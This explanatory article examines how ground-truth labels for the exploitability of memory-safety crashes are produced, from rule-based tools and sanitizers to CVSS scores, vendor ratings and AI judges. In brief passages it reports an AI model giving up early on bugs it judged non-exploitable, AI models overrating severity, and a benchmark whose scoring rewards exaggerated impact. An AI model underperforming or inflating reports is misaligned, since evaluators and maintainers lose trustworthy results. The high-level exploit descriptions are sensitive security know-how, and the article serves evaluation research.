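# Ground truth for whether a memory-safety crash is exploitable

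## What an exploitability label claims

A software flaw is exploitable if an attacker can turn it into a working attack. The question of exploitability arises most often for memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. A buffer overflow, for instance, writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. A crash is often the first sign of such a bug. Someone then has to triage the crash, which means deciding what caused it, whether it matters for security and how urgently to fix it. Security engineers used to do all of this themselves, but AI systems now do part of it. To measure how well an AI system triages, an evaluator compares its verdicts with labels, the recorded answers for a set of crashes. The score is only as reliable as the labels, which can be wrong. Errors in the labels are usually called label noise.

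### From a crash to a working exploit

From at least 2003 until September 2016, c-ares, a C library that programs use to look up internet hostnames, miscalculated the size of a buffer. For a hostname ending in an escaped dot, it reserved one byte too few on the heap (the pool of memory that a program draws on while it runs) and wrote one byte, usually with the value 1, past the end of the buffer. Fuzzers, which feed programs random inputs and watch for faults, are good at finding bugs like this. Hanno Böck (2016), replying to the project's announcement on a security mailing list, reported that the fuzzer libFuzzer found it within seconds without any sample inputs. The fuzzer produces a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the bug and often does nothing beyond crashing the target. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-5180*, the Linux vendor's page on the bug, lists a possible crash as the effect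 and rates the impact Moderate.

An outside researcher had already used the same byte to build an exploit. One of the library's maintainers outlines it in daniel.haxx.se's *a single byte write opened a root execution exploit* (2016). Google's operating system ChromeOS ran an internal web proxy that used c-ares. The stray byte altered the memory allocator's records of neighbouring blocks, so the proxy could reuse memory that another part of the program still needed. Control over that overlap is a primitive, a capability gained on the way to an exploit. Several steps later the researcher had a functional exploit, code that achieves the full security effect. It let JavaScript on a web page run the attacker's commands as root, the account with complete control of the machine. The write-up ran to 37 pages, and the reward was 100,000 dollars. This route would have failed if the stray byte had been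 a 2 instead of a 1.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures the distance between a crash and an exploit by dividing it into 16 capabilities on five levels: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives inside the target's own sandbox, gaining primitives over the whole process, and taking control of execution. Lee and Brumley tested AI models on 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused a crash, but only one of them ever ran arbitrary code, and it did so on one bug. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then closed to the public, ran arbitrary code on 18.

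### Five conditions

Whether a bug is exploitable depends on the effect the attacker wants, the exact build of the software, the mitigations in force (defences that make exploitation harder without removing the bug, such as randomised memory addresses), the access the attacker starts with, and the effort allowed. An exploitability label is incomplete without these details.

Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, exploited a flaw in Dolby's UDC audio decoder on the Pixel 9 phone, which decodes incoming audio messages before the user has touched them. Macs and iPhones run the same decoder, but their build includes a compiler-inserted bounds check that stops the out-of-bounds write. Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on those devices so far. The flaw has a single CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, so a dataset with one row per CVE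 can hold only one exploitability label for both builds.

An exploitability label depends just as much on the effect the attacker wants. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 real bugs, counts an attempt as successful only if it ends in unauthorised code execution. *SoK*, a survey of memory-error defences by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, uses the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed as an example of information leakage. Heartbleed exposed cryptographic keys through unauthorised reads alone, so an attack using it would count as a failure under a code-execution rule.

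Builds differ in less obvious ways too. One V8 bug in ExploitGym came with a PoC that crashed only a debug build, which developers use for testing. On the release build, the PoC raised a harmless error, so a triager who tried it there would have had good reason to dismiss the bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found another way to trigger the bug on the release build and reached code execution with several mitigations switched off, but it failed with them on. When Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successes across the benchmark with standard mitigations enabled, the number of working exploits fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5.

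In the Dolby case, an attacker has more access to a phone than to a television. Project Zero points out that a smart TV playing audio only from a few trusted streaming services gives an attacker far less opportunity than a phone that decodes any audio it receives.

Labels omit effort more often than any other condition. Project Zero says the Dolby exploit took eight person-weeks. A basic exploit for a second bug, in a Pixel driver called BigWave, took three weeks, and the team estimates that working address randomisation in the kernel would have added about six more. It might not have attempted the exploit in that case, and an exploitable bug would then have been recorded in a dataset as having no exploit. Time limits have the same effect on AI systems. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from two hours per bug to six, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the first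 two hours. If the other four conditions stay constant, extra effort can change a label from "no" to "yes" but never from "yes" to "no". A negative label is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how much effort was made.

### Four questions under one word

Even when the conditions are fixed, datasets use "exploitable" to mean different things. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) defines exploitability as the likelihood that someone will develop a functional exploit. The paper distinguishes this from use in real attacks, which also depends on how fast users patch, on network defences and on what attackers choose to target. Its definition is a forecast about people, so it differs from the technical question of whether an exploit is possible, and both differ from severity.

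The c-ares bug has a different answer under each heading. The project's advisory, c-ares' *ares_create_query single byte out of buffer write* (2016), reports a demonstrated exploit on a real system but no known attacks. Intruder's *CVE-2016-5180* (2016), a vulnerability database entry, lists a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score of 9.8 out of 10 for the bug, which Red Hat rated Moderate.

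| Question | Label sources that bear on it | Answer for the c-ares bug |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone build an exploit? | Exploits built on purpose; less directly, rules applied to the crash and expert judgement | Yes, on ChromeOS in 2016 |
| Will someone build one? | Public exploits, which show that somebody did and published it | Yes |
| Will attackers use one? | Records of real attacks, such as the KEV catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities that the US agency CISA keeps | No known case when the advisory came out |
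| How bad would it be? | Severity ratings | Moderate (Red Hat), 9.8 of 10 (CVSS) |

If attackers used an exploit, somebody built it, so exploitation was possible. The absence of recorded attacks or of a public exploit doesn't show that exploitation is impossible. A bug missing from the attack records may have a public exploit, and a bug with no public exploit may have a private one or simply have attracted nobody's interest. Severity ratings don't fit into this order of use, existence and possibility. Android rated the Dolby flaw Moderate and Samsung rated it Critical, although both were rating the same bug on Android phones. In the c-ares case, a reader's comment under the maintainer's post offers a sensible explanation for the low rating: Red Hat rates bugs for its own products, and its Linux is very different from ChromeOS.

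### Why "no" is harder to prove than "yes"

Project Zero (2026) built the exploit chain to answer vendors and security researchers who had doubted that bugs like the Dolby one were exploitable on a modern phone. A working exploit proves that a bug is exploitable under the conditions in which the exploit ran, provided the exploit uses that bug. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets, but only 157 of those attacks used the bug it had been given.

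A failed attempt to exploit a crash establishes much less than a successful one. Wang and colleagues list several possible causes of failure in their benchmark, including refusals on safety grounds, misuse of tools, and bugs that may not be exploitable. Not every task has a reference exploit, so they cannot always tell these causes apart.

Thomas Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, argues that a shortage of time or skill is not the only reason exploitability is hard to determine. He models the program the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with a rule for which state follows each input. The real software is meant to imitate that machine on a general-purpose processor. While the software works properly, every processor state either corresponds to an intended state or is part of a transition between intended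 states. Dullien calls all other processor states weird states, and a memory-safety bug can put the processor into one.

Once the processor is in a weird state, the program usually keeps running and applies operations meant for valid data to data that has no meaning in the design. The attacker can keep sending input, and each input changes memory in ways nobody planned. A sequence of inputs therefore works like a program for an accidental computer, the "weird machine" of the title. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for that machine that violates a security property of the intended design. This definition does not require the attacker to divert the flow of execution, so a test that checks only for diverted execution can miss exploits.

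Calling a bug unexploitable then means claiming that no such program exists, starting from any weird state the bug can reach. Nobody designed or documented the instruction set, the number of states is unknown, and many bugs let an attacker choose among several starting points. Dullien recalls cases in which much of the field was confidently wrong about exploitability, including flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, and random bit flips caused by faulty memory hardware.

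Dullien also shows that a proof of non-exploitability is possible in a narrow case, using a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number, and returns a secret to whoever submits its password. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess, so after *n* exchanges with the server, the chance of having obtained the defender's secret is at most *n*/2³². The attacker may stop the program once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of memory outside seven protected cells. Dullien writes the server in two versions. One keeps the pairs in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next, and flipping one bit of such an address is enough to extract the secret. The other keeps them in a flat array, and Dullien shows that anything an attacker achieves with the flip could be achieved without it in at most 10,000 extra exchanges.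 The chance of success therefore stays below about (*n* + 10,000)/2³², so the flip adds at most roughly two in a million.

That proof needed a complete specification, a 45-line program and a strict limit on what the attacker could corrupt. It does not cover an attacker who flips two bits. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that even programs with proofs contain weird machines wherever the proof fails to capture and rule out some computation. Browsers and kernels have no complete specification. In practice, the nearest thing to such a proof is a build in which the corruption cannot happen, like the bounds-checked Dolby decoder. A negative label is weaker when it relies on a mitigation that acts later in the attack, because such defences often fail once an assumption about the attacker or the deployment changes, as Jacobs and colleagues document. Researchers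 took more than a decade to show that randomising the location of code could not alone stop attacks that reuse the program's existing code.

Most datasets contain some positive labels backed by evidence and a large number of unlabelled bugs, for which nobody has shown an exploit. Many datasets record the unlabelled bugs as "not exploitable". Suciu and colleagues note that some of these negatives are bound to be wrong at any given date, since exploits may appear later or stay secret. The labelling rate, written *c*, is the share of truly exploitable bugs that have a positive label.

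### Scoring a triage verdict

Developers of AI safety evaluations want to score triage partly because picking out promising bugs is a step towards exploiting them, and counting finished exploits is a poor measure of that skill. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview system card that the model can "reliably recognize which bugs are most exploitable". The evidence is that almost every successful run in a Firefox test relied on the same two bugs, whichever crashes the run started from. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed those two bugs. Anthropic guesses, from a few transcripts, that Sonnet had spotted the same pair but could not turn them into primitives. If that is right, Sonnet's triage was better than its exploit count suggested. Bad triage can also lower the count. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after judging a bug non-exploitable, and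 it had 7 successes, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Defenders need to judge exploitability because many reported vulnerabilities are still waiting for patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software, and knew of patches for 629. Critical and high-severity findings go to maintainers first, so a triage error can change which bugs wait. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on 27 findings that had later severity ratings. The model's own rating differed from the later one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of those. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the burden of false alarms as asymmetric, because a plausible but wrong report is easy to generate and slow to check.

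Some other tests now use triage verdicts in their scoring. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), an AI judge sorts each reported crash by impact. A bug that raises the attacker's privileges scores as much as 16 bugs that only crash the machine, so one wrong verdict can change a finding's score by a factor of 16.

Scoring begins with a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented: 1,000 crashes, of which 100 are truly exploitable under fixed conditions.

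| | Truly exploitable | Truly not exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| **System answers "exploitable"** | 80 true positives | 40 false positives |
| **System answers "not exploitable"** | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives |

Precision is the share of bugs labeled exploitable that are exploitable, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of exploitable bugs that the system labels exploitable, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-exploitable bugs that the system labels non-exploitable, here 860 of 900, or about 96%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%. Accuracy overstates performance when exploitable bugs are rare, because a system that labeled every bug non-exploitable would reach 90% on this set with a recall of zero.

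In a real test set, evaluators can see only the labels, not the true columns. Suppose that 10 of the 40 false positives were exploitable bugs for which nobody had yet built an exploit. The system's true precision would be 75%, and the evaluator would be counting ten correct answers as errors.

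## Verdicts computed from the crash

The easiest exploitability labels to produce come from the crash alone. A program inspects the crashed process, applies fixed rules and returns a verdict, so an evaluator can label thousands of crashes without anyone studying the bugs.

### Microsoft's !exploitable

Microsoft fuzzed Windows Vista for 14 months before releasing it, in more than 350 million runs. Its engineers needed a quick way to sort the crashes, and in 2009 they published !exploitable, a tool that grew out of this work and runs inside the Windows debugger. According to Microsoft's *exploitable crash analyzer now available* (2009), the tool groups similar crashes and gives each crash one of four verdicts: "Exploitable", "Probably Exploitable", "Probably Not Exploitable" or "Unknown".

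The tool groups crashes by hashing the stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when the program failed. It rates each crash by the type of failure and the faulting instruction, the one the processor was executing at that moment. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the rating as a set of rules of thumb combined with a simple taint analysis, which tracks how data flows through a program. The tool rates a crash "Exploitable" if the processor tried to execute an illegal instruction, on the assumption that an attacker diverted the program there. A division by zero gets the lowest rating.

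The rules lean towards "Exploitable" because a crash reveals little about what the attacker controls. When a memory copy fails, the attacker might control the destination, source and length, or only one of them. The tool's developers assumed that the attacker controls all three. In Microsoft's *The History of the !exploitable Crash Analyzer*, they admit that this is probably untrue, but they accept the false alarms because they consider the coding error serious anyway. That is reasonable for a developer deciding what to fix, but it makes the verdict poor ground truth for exploitability.

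The assumption is even weaker outside fuzzing, because a fuzzer feeds in bad data the way an attacker would, while an ordinary crash may involve data that no attacker can reach. The developers also leave mitigations out of the rating. The verdict settles only one of the five conditions that a complete label needs, which is the build.

This lean does not mean most crashes get the top rating. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft to launch exploitability analysis tool* reports an in-house trial in which the tool reduced 57 crashes to nine bugs and rated eight of the nine "Probably Not Exploitable".

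Other developers built similar rules into tools for other systems, including the "exploitable" plugin for the GDB debugger and Apple's CrashWrangler. Manès and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically studied whether such tools were correct. Park, Kim and Son (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning*, ran the GDB plugin on 766 crashes of JavaScript engines, the browser components that run scripts. They already knew whether the browser vendors had treated each underlying bug as a security bug.

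| GDB plugin's verdict | Crashes from security bugs | Crashes from other bugs | Share from security bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 269 | 197 | 58% |
| Probably exploitable | 40 | 140 | 22% |
| Probably not exploitable | 15 | 52 | 22% |
| Unknown | 44 | 9 | 83% |

Park and colleagues counted the first two verdicts as "yes" and excluded the unknowns. Recall was 0.95 and precision 0.48. Labeling all 713 remaining crashes "exploitable" would have given a precision of 0.45, so the rules added very little. Crashes with either of the two middle verdicts were equally likely to come from security bugs. Most of the unknowns were security bugs, so dropping them makes a test set unrepresentative.

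### Sanitizer reports

A sanitizer is a checker that developers compile into a program to catch errors as they happen. AddressSanitizer catches memory errors in ordinary programs, and KASAN does the same in the Linux kernel. Their reports give the type of bug, such as a use of freed memory, whether the program was reading or writing, and how many bytes it tried to access. Google's fuzzing service ClusterFuzz turns the report into a label by using the bug type to rate severity.

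Many crashes never get a usable type. In the AddressSanitizer results that Park and colleagues list, 190 of 232 crashes from security bugs fell under generic headings such as "invalid memory access". They excluded those crashes and calculated a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.60 from the rest. If the 190 counted as misses, recall would be about 0.11.

The size of the access is no better a guide to exploitability. The c-ares exploit needed only a one-byte write, while some very large overflows are nearly useless to an attacker.

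### A crash that looks harmless and one that looks alarming

*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a Linux kernel bug in which a loop runs past the end of an array and reads a pointer from the memory beyond it. KASAN reports an out-of-bounds read. If the kernel keeps running, it almost always crashes a few lines later because the pointer is invalid, which makes the bug look even less useful. But an attacker who controls the neighbouring memory can supply a valid pointer. The same code then writes to an address the attacker chose and later calls a function whose address the attacker also chose. Zou and colleagues wrote an exploit that took control of execution this way. Kernel developers had taken almost four months to fix the bug, and nobody had assigned it a CVE.

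The opposite error appears in a short program that Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, wrote as an illustration. The program removes a 40-byte header from a message and copies the rest into a 256-byte buffer. If the input is shorter than 40 bytes, the subtraction wraps around and the program tries to copy almost 2⁶⁴ bytes. This is a write past the end of a stack buffer, which sounds very dangerous. However, the attacker cannot bring the length below 2⁶⁴ − 40, so the program always crashes before the overwritten data is of any use. Even this "no" depends on the surrounding program, since in software with several threads another thread might use the damaged memory before the crash.

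A second overflow in the same program occurs when the input is longer than 296 bytes. The attacker can then choose a copy length from 257 to 296 and overwrite up to 40 bytes with chosen data, enough to redirect the program when its main function returns. Both overflows are the same type of bug, so a label based on type alone cannot distinguish them.

### How often "low-risk" kernel bugs hide something worse

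Zou and colleagues also measured how common the first kind of error is. Google's syzbot service fuzzes the Linux kernel continuously and titles each report after the first error it detects. The team called a bug high-risk if it gave an attacker one of three primitives: a write to unintended memory, a function call through a pointer taken from bad memory, or the release of memory that the kernel should not release. They called everything else, including bad reads and plain kernel warnings, low-risk. After removing duplicates and reports without a working PoC, they had 1,170 low-risk bugs left.

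They searched for hidden primitives in three stages:

1. A modified fuzzer varied the PoC for up to three hours and kept the kernel running after the first error wherever possible. About half of the new errors turned out to come from unrelated bugs. The team therefore used this stage only on bugs that already had a patch, which let them check whether a new error had the same cause.
2. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, traced where data from the bad memory could flow.
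3. Symbolic execution, which treats selected data as unknowns and solves for values that lead down a given path, tested whether the kernel could reach the dangerous operations.

The search found high-risk primitives in 183 of the 1,170 bugs (16%). Of these, 173 included a write and 42 included a call through a bad function pointer. Among bugs first reported as out-of-bounds reads or reads of freed memory, 137 of 287 (48%) were high-risk, compared with 46 of 883 (5%) among warnings and other kernel errors. A rule that marks every bad read as low-risk would have been wrong about almost half of these bugs.

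Turning a high-risk primitive into an exploit takes further work. In the symbolic execution stage, Zou and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fill the whole freed or neighbouring object with chosen data. !exploitable relies on a similar assumption. They did not try to defeat the kernel's mitigations, but they did take control of execution in three cases that they followed up by hand. The search had time limits and missed some primitives, so more of the remaining 987 bugs may be high-risk.

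These labels also affect how quickly developers fix bugs. In syzbot's records, they took an average of 29 days to fix out-of-bounds writes and 89 days to fix out-of-bounds reads.

*SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent and much rougher check, based on 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs. About a quarter had a harmless-looking symptom such as a warning or a hang, and in 10.8% of those the fix changed code relevant to memory safety. Such a fix suggests a memory-safety bug but does not show that an attacker could have gained a primitive.

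### Measuring what the attacker controls

Lacombe and Bardin propose a label that can distinguish their two overflows. Their tool reruns the crashing input and uses symbolic execution to collect the conditions that any input must meet to follow the same path to the bug. It uses these conditions to compute the domain of control, the set of values an attacker can give to a quantity such as the length of a write. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest possible values and looks for a value between them that no input can produce. If there is one, it splits the range at that point and repeats the search on both parts.

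Counting the possible values isn't enough, because each of the two overflows allows exactly 40 lengths. Lacombe and Bardin therefore give each value *x* a weight *w*(*x*) for how useful it is to an attacker:

score = (sum of *w*(*x*) over the domain of control) / (sum of *w*(*x*) over all values the variable could hold)

The weight for an overflow of *x* bytes is *w*(*x*) = 1/(*x* ln 2), which favours short overflows because they reach nearby data without crashing the program. The controllable overflow scores about log₂(41)/64, or 0.084, and the uncontrollable one is very close to zero.

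The scores, grouped into low, medium and high, matched a manual analysis on all 15 test bugs, while unweighted counts matched on seven. Lacombe and Bardin did the manual analysis themselves and also chose the weights, which weakens this evidence. Their result for CVE-2022-30790, a bug in the U-Boot boot loader, is more convincing. Earlier analysts had believed that the bug let an attacker write anywhere in memory. The tool found that it gave an attacker no more capability than a related bug that was useful only for crashing the device. When Lacombe and Bardin read the code, they found security checks that the earlier analysts must have missed.

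The measure can also lower the rating of crashes that look clearly exploitable. Five of the test bugs corrupt a code pointer, which determines what the program executes next, but three of them scored zero. In at least two of the three, the overwriting data comes from a text string, which cannot contain the zero bytes that a valid address needs on 64-bit Linux. A zero score does not prove that a bug is unexploitable, since the tool follows only the path taken by one input. Someone also has to choose suitable weights for each kind of bug.

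### Classifiers trained on past verdicts

Before language models did much of this work, researchers tried replacing hand-written rules with classifiers trained on labelled crashes. *Exniffer* (Tripathi, Grieco and Rawat, 2018) used features from memory dumps and the processor's record of recent branches, and reported high accuracy. According to Park and colleagues, its dataset had 523 crashes, 166 of them labelled exploitable, so a classifier that always answered "not exploitable" would have been right 68% of the time.

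Park and colleagues built a classifier, CRScope, from the JavaScript crashes described above. They collected 165 tests that triggered security bugs and 174 that triggered other bugs, then spent nine months validating them and rebuilding old versions of the engines in Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's browsers. A bug counted as a security bug if it had a CVE or had earned a reward from Google. The other group contained crashing bugs with neither, which means many were labelled non-security only because nobody had classed them as security problems.

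Park and colleagues trained CRScope on older crashes and tested it on newer ones, which is how a triage tool would work in practice. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. CRScope reached 0.85 on Microsoft's engine, 0.89 on Chrome's and 0.93 on Firefox's. A version using most of Exniffer's features scored 0.69, 0.86 and 0.77 on the same engines. They had balanced the two classes by duplicating crashes from the smaller one, so CRScope's precision of 0.84 to 0.95 would be lower where security bugs are rare.

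Some of the features that CRScope relied on have a plausible link to memory corruption, such as the signal the operating system used to stop the program. Others are names of engine components that had often appeared in past security bugs. For Firefox's engine, the most important feature was a sequence of function calls that the engine makes whenever it runs a test file. In the dataset, 83% of crashes with that sequence came from non-security bugs, but Park and colleagues concluded that the sequence has no security meaning.

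A classifier trained on old verdicts learns to predict what the vendor's staff would have decided, including their mistakes. Park and colleagues cite two Chrome bugs that reporters filed as non-security and that were recognised as security bugs only after five and ten months. If such errors remain in both the training and test data, a classifier scores higher for repeating them, while an AI system that correctly identifies the danger loses points. The labels may also come from the rules the classifier is supposed to improve on. Park and colleagues report that another tool, ExploiMeter, was trained on labels from !exploitable.

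### A language model as judge

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* uses a newer way of labelling crashes. Its judge replays each PoC on four fresh pairs of virtual machines and accepts only crashes that it can reproduce. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, then assigns the impact in a single query, without tools. The model receives the error codes and stack traces from the replays, along with a stack trace and a written explanation of the bug from the AI agent that found it. It does not see the PoC's source code, and nobody tries to exploit the bug.

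The model follows a fixed table based on the kind of error and how an attacker can reach it. Memory corruption that a local user can trigger counts as privilege escalation, an out-of-bounds read as information disclosure, and a crash on a null pointer as denial of service. Corruption through network traffic or an attached disk image usually counts as remote code execution. These categories are about as coarse as those of !exploitable, but the model can use more than the final crash. For example, if an out-of-bounds write leads to a null-pointer crash, the bug counts as a write. But the label then depends on how well the agent explained its finding.

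The benchmark's developers tested the judge on 30 public kernel vulnerabilities, asking it about each one nine times. It agreed with the vendor's impact label in 257 of 270 answers, or 95%. Every wrong answer classified a privilege-escalation bug as information disclosure. The vendor had placed 23 of the 30 bugs in the two most serious classes, so only seven could show whether the judge rates minor bugs too highly.

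In another test, the judge rejected all 30 reports in which the developers had paired a real crash with a false explanation of its cause. The test included no reports that identified the right bug but exaggerated its impact, which is the error that would benefit an agent in a benchmark that rewards impact. When people reviewed the judge's verdicts on the agents' real reports, they raised some impact labels and lowered others.

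Information disclosure was the largest class in the main experiment, with 114 of 248 findings. The judge also put the serious bugs it underrated in this class, and in the Linux study, bugs reported as bad reads most often turned out to have a stronger primitive. Each finding that should have been classed as privilege escalation would be worth $8,000 instead of $2,000 in the benchmark's scoring.

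## CVSS scores and vendor severity ratings

Disclosed vulnerabilities usually come with a severity rating, so an evaluator can download labels for thousands of bugs without replaying any crashes. The best-known rating is the CVSS score, where 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or above is Critical. One line of code can then label every bug above a cut-off as "exploitable". CVSS also has a component called exploitability, but it measures something much narrower than the word suggests.

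### How the formula works

An assessor scores a bug by filling in eight base metrics. Four describe what an attack requires: the attack vector (from physical access to network access), the attack complexity, the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last metric, scope, records whether an attack can affect resources outside the security authority of the vulnerable component.

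Each answer has a fixed weight. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives this formula for exploitability:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

If the scope is unchanged, the formula for impact is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

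The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A bug with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, a different impact formula applies and the total rises by 8%.

Suppose a network server has two bugs that an attacker can trigger without a login or any action by a user. One is a null pointer dereference that crashes the server. The other is a heap overflow that the assessor assumes an attacker could use to run code. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the weights as 0.85 for network access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction. A High rating for any of the three kinds of damage has a weight of 0.56.

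| | Null pointer crash | Heap overflow (assessor assumes code execution) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 3.887 |
| High damage to | Availability | Confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873 |
| Sum | 7.482 | 9.760 |
| Base score | 7.5 (High) | 9.8 (Critical) |

Both bugs have an exploitability value of 3.9, the highest the formula allows, which means an attacker can easily reach and trigger them. The value does not measure how hard it is to turn corrupted memory into control of the program, which is the difficult part of most memory-safety exploits.

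### Why the score is circular as ground truth

The 7.5 and 9.8 scores differ only in the impact the assessor assumed. An assessor who relied on the PoC alone, and saw only a server crash, would have scored the overflow 7.5 too.

Assessors are supposed to make such assumptions. According to the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case impact". For a heap overflow, that often means code execution, whether or not anyone has tried to achieve it. Using such a score as ground truth for exploitability is circular, because the score already includes a guess about whether the bug is exploitable.

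If an evaluator labels bugs with CVSS scores of 9.0 or more as exploitable, an AI system that calls every heap overflow exploitable would do well. A system that recognised an overflow as useless to an attacker, like one of Lacombe and Bardin's two examples, would be marked wrong if the bug scored 9.8.

Lowering the cut-off to 7.0 creates a different problem. Sophos works through the example of a bug that exposes confidential data but does no other damage. It has the same weights as the null pointer crash, with confidentiality in place of availability, so it also scores 7.5. No cut-off can separate a serious leak like Heartbleed from a plain crash with the same score.

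The CVSS formula has no firmer basis than the assessors' inputs. A draft report by NIST (2022) states that ground truth for CVSS measurements "has not been available", so the experts who maintain the equations rely on their own opinion. The final version, NIST (2022), tests how well the version 3 equation captures that opinion. A good result means the formula reflects what the experts think, but the experts could still be wrong about which bugs attackers can exploit.

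### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, gives mitigations a clearer place in the score. Assessors now rate attack complexity as high if an attacker must get past built-in defences such as address randomisation. Assessors still assume the impact, however. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a vendor issues the base score for a reasonable worst case in an unmitigated environment, and the organisations that use the software then refine that score.

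One of the refinements is a metric called exploit maturity. Google Cloud's *Grafeas V1 API* lists three substantive values for it, "Attacked", "Proof-of-concept" and "Unreported", plus "Not defined". The vendor does not supply the value, although it looks like the label an evaluator needs. The specification text in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* makes the consumer of the score responsible for filling it in.

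According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the calculation uses the most severe value if nobody sets the Exploit Maturity metric. A bug that nobody has checked for exploits therefore gets the same score as one that attackers are already exploiting, if their other metrics match.

The version 4.0 values also don't distinguish a proof of concept from a functional exploit that nobody has used in an attack. This distinction matters for exploitability, and the corresponding version 3 metric had separate values for proofs of concept and functional exploits. The c-ares exploit for ChromeOS was functional but had not been used in an attack when the project published its advisory.

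### Who assigns the scores now

Until April 2026, many bugs had two CVSS scores. One came from the CVE Numbering Authority that issued the CVE, often the software's vendor. The other came from NIST, whose analysts scored every CVE for its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), even if the submitter had already scored it.

NIST (2026) ended this practice on 15 April because its analysts could not keep up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the analysts added scores and other details to nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the three groups that NIST now prioritizes: bugs in CISA's KEV catalogue, bugs affecting US federal systems, and bugs in software that the US government classes as critical.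 Other new CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. It also no longer routinely adds its own score to a CVE that already has one from the submitter. Anyone can ask for an exception by email.

Under these rules, NIST routinely scores a new CVE only if it belongs to a priority group and arrives without a score. The volume of new CVEs has continued to grow. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new CVEs to AI-assisted bug hunting. Even at its record 2025 pace, the NVD team would have analysed fewer than half of the 2026 entries.

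This affects any test set built from NVD data. Scores from before and after April 2026 come from different assessors under different rules. Keeping only the bugs that NIST still analyses would tilt the set towards those with known attacks, because bugs in the KEV catalogue are one of the groups NIST prioritises. Most new bugs also lack the second score that used to reveal disagreements.

The quality of the remaining labels probably depends on who submitted them. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) examined a different NVD field, the type of weakness behind each bug, in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* They used an AI tool to compare the recorded type with the code and the patch for 15,556 open-source CVEs. The recorded type matched exactly in 49.7% of cases. Most of the other labels were imprecise but defensible, and 3.6% contradicted the evidence. The assigning organisation predicted label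 quality better than the year, project, programming language or severity did. Groups with many memory-safety bugs had less precise labels than groups with many injection flaws.

The tool matched a manual label on only 85 of 100 test cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a manual check confirmed 434 of the 564 apparent errors. Such errors can carry over into severity scores. In an example from Nong and colleagues, a record describes a heap buffer overflow, but the patch and sanitizer output show an out-of-bounds read. An assessor who relied on the description might assume the bug allows code execution when it only discloses memory contents.

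NIST may automate more of this work. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency asked in August for public comments on modernizing the NVD. If language models begin to assign NVD scores, an evaluator who tests a model against those scores will partly measure how well two models agree.

### What vendors presume

Some vendors also publish their own ratings. Microsoft's experts have rated bugs on its Exploitability Index since 2008 to help customers judge how likely attacks are. The index has four values, from "Exploitation Detected" to "Exploitation Unlikely". The top value means that attacks have already happened, while the other three are forecasts. A low value may mean only that Microsoft expects attackers to ignore the bug, so an evaluator cannot treat "Exploitation Unlikely" as "not exploitable".

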